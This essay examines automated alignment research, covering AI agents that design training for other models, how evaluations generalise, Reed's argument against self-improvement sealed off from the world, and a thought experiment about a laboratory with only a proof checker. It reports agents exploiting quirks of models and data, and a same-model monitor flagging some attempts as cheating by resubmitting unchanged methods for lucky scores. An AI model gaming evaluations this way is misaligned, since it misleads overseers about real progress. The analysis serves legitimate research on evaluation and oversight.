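Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that look for better ways to train other models. In the first experiment, from April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one. People chose the measure, which was 0 if the strong model did only as well as its weaker teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

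That result was for chat tasks. On tasks the agents had not seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

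The second experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, gave the agents more varied tests. The targets were ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and answering confidently without knowing. For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training for a small open model and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was

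(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This is good evidence that it is much harder to pass several different tests of the same thing with a trick than to pass one.

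The evaluation is weaker evidence about abilities that its tests left out, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure. It could also miss losses in the abilities it did test. It rejected a method for lowering scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after did not overlap. On a test of 500 questions, a method that lowered the score from 80% to 73% would pass.

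They also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of behaviour in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The search here optimised the audit itself, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside it.

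A weaker model can evidently help to improve a stronger one, at least when people supply the test. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that this model would judge acceptable.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

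In all these systems, people had supplied a test. Reed argues, for three reasons, that AI systems would fail if they tried to become good at everything from inside a data centre.

The first is that ability comes from practice. He notes that models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. He also points to companies that build training exercises for AI laboratories. One says that each exercise takes an engineer a week and corrects a single observed weakness. If practising a few things made models good at everything, laboratories wouldn't need to buy so many separate exercises.

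The evidence so far is that skill does transfer from domains where answers are easy to check, but less so as tasks become less similar. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised scores on planning, medicine and common sense, though some of the gains probably came from answering in the right format. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes carried over between coding benchmarks, but these are closely related tasks. Reed allows that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says companies would have demonstrated it by now if it did. Nobody has measured how much skill transfers to something like negotiation.

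Reed's second claim is that the data needed for practice mostly don't exist. The internet is full of writing about tasks but has few records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. He compares training a model for most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude writes fluent advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

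One reply is that models could learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help where there are no examples. But a person starting a new job also has no experience of doing it. She has read or heard descriptions of the work, and she learns the rest as she goes. A system that learned quickly enough could do the same after deployment.

Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems. The ARC-AGI-3 games weaken that argument, because they measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, and a laboratory can invent as many such games as it likes. The laboratory still couldn't tell whether the system that was best at learning games would also be best at learning diplomacy.

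Reed's third claim is that nobody can simulate the missing data. A simulated customer has only the preferences its designer gave it, while millions of people reveal their real preferences when they decide what to buy. Reed takes this point from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. He adds that systems in a data centre couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and cites METR's finding that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass automatic tests.

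An incomplete simulation can still be useful. Iacob and colleagues had AI agents design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When their system put gradually larger obstacles in the robot's path, all five searches for rewards produced ones that could also teach it to jump, compared with three of five searches without obstacles. Five searches are few, and both tasks used simulated robots, but more varied practice seems to have helped with a task the practice didn't include.

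A laboratory could also run small trials in the real world, such as letting a system manage one shop before trusting it with a chain. These trials would expose gross failures quickly, but detecting a five-point difference in success can take hundreds of cases, and it may take a year to tell whether a system manages a shop well. Reed accepts that laboratories might rebuild parts of the economy and counts this as contact with the real world, so the disagreement is about how much contact a system needs.

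Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on what particular people want. It is weaker for reasoning, since some rules of good inference don't depend on the setting.

### Better tests of better tests

A system might make up for the lack of tests by writing its own. It then needs some way to tell whether a new test is better than the old one. If it uses another test for that, it needs a way to judge that test too, and so on without end.

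Iacob and colleagues end this regress at their fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. If each evaluator's estimated accuracy on these is within η of its true accuracy, a new evaluator can be worse than the one it replaces by at most 2η. If η is two percentage points, for example, a replacement could be up to four points less accurate. These losses could add up over several replacements if the estimates happened to favour the worse evaluator each time, so the fixed set needs to be large.

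The method worked less well when they tried to correct the reviewer that favoured AI-written papers. They rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier one had accepted. The search found a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%. It agreed with the known verdicts 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer it was meant to improve on.

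The corrected reviewer was therefore worse by the fixed standard. Iacob and colleagues preferred it because they thought a reviewer should be equally strict with people and machines. That may well be right, but nothing in the known verdicts required it, and a system that looked only at those verdicts would have kept the lenient reviewer.

The system could also look for disagreements between its own tests, as Regnault did with his thermometers. This exposes some bad tests, but it doesn't expose a fault that all the tests share, and tests written by one model are likely to share many faults.

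In practice, people still supply the standard. In a fuller report on the April experiment, Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

### A sealed laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has plenty of computing power and a program that checks formal proofs without error. It starts with a language model trained on human writing. After that, it has no access to outside people, customers, experiments or news, and the proof checker is its only source of feedback from outside the model. Its task is to determine whether each new version of the model reasons better than the last.

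A laboratory can learn a great deal about mathematical reasoning by giving every version of a model the same 10,000 statements and counting how many each one proves within an hour. If the test includes both algebra and geometry, the laboratory will see when a new version gets better at algebra and worse at geometry. A failure is less informative than a success, because a statement that the model can't prove may be false or only difficult.

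The checker can also help with abilities that don't look like proving theorems:

- **Noticing that a question has no answer.** The laboratory can ask for the value of x given only that x + y = 10. It can prove that 3 and 4 both fit, so a model that gives a definite answer is wrong.
- **Finding patterns.** It can generate a hidden rule, show the model some examples and ask for the next one. It knows the right answer because it made the rule.
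- **Self-knowledge.** It can ask the model how likely it is to prove a statement within an hour, then let it try.

So if the model in the invented case had stopped noticing false assumptions in mathematics, the laboratory could have detected it. The laboratory could also measure transfer to problems kept out of training. If the model improved at fifty very different kinds of untrained problem, the laboratory would have some reason to think that the model's reasoning was improving in general.

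It couldn't check the step from those fifty kinds to other sorts of reasoning. Suppose a lease requires the tenant to leave the flat "in good order", and the model turns this into a formal condition. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the condition, but not that a court would read the phrase that way. If later versions of the model became worse at reading leases, all their proofs could still be valid and the number of proved statements could still rise.

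The laboratory also couldn't find out which of its invented problems resemble real ones. A model might become excellent at finding the kinds of hidden rules the laboratory generates but be poor at finding the kinds doctors meet. More computing power wouldn't reveal this, because that would require information about the problems doctors face.

Building Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would not help either, although a perfect proof checker seems to be just what that design needs. A proof that a change is beneficial requires a formal definition of benefit. If benefit is defined only as theorems proved per hour, the proof shows only that the change increases that rate.

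A small supply of outside verdicts would make a large difference. Suppose someone had left the laboratory 1,000 leases, diagnoses and witness statements, each with an expert's assessment, before locking the doors. Those would usually be enough to reveal a five-point fall in average accuracy. But the cases would become less reliable as a test as the laboratory used them to choose between versions, and it could not get more.
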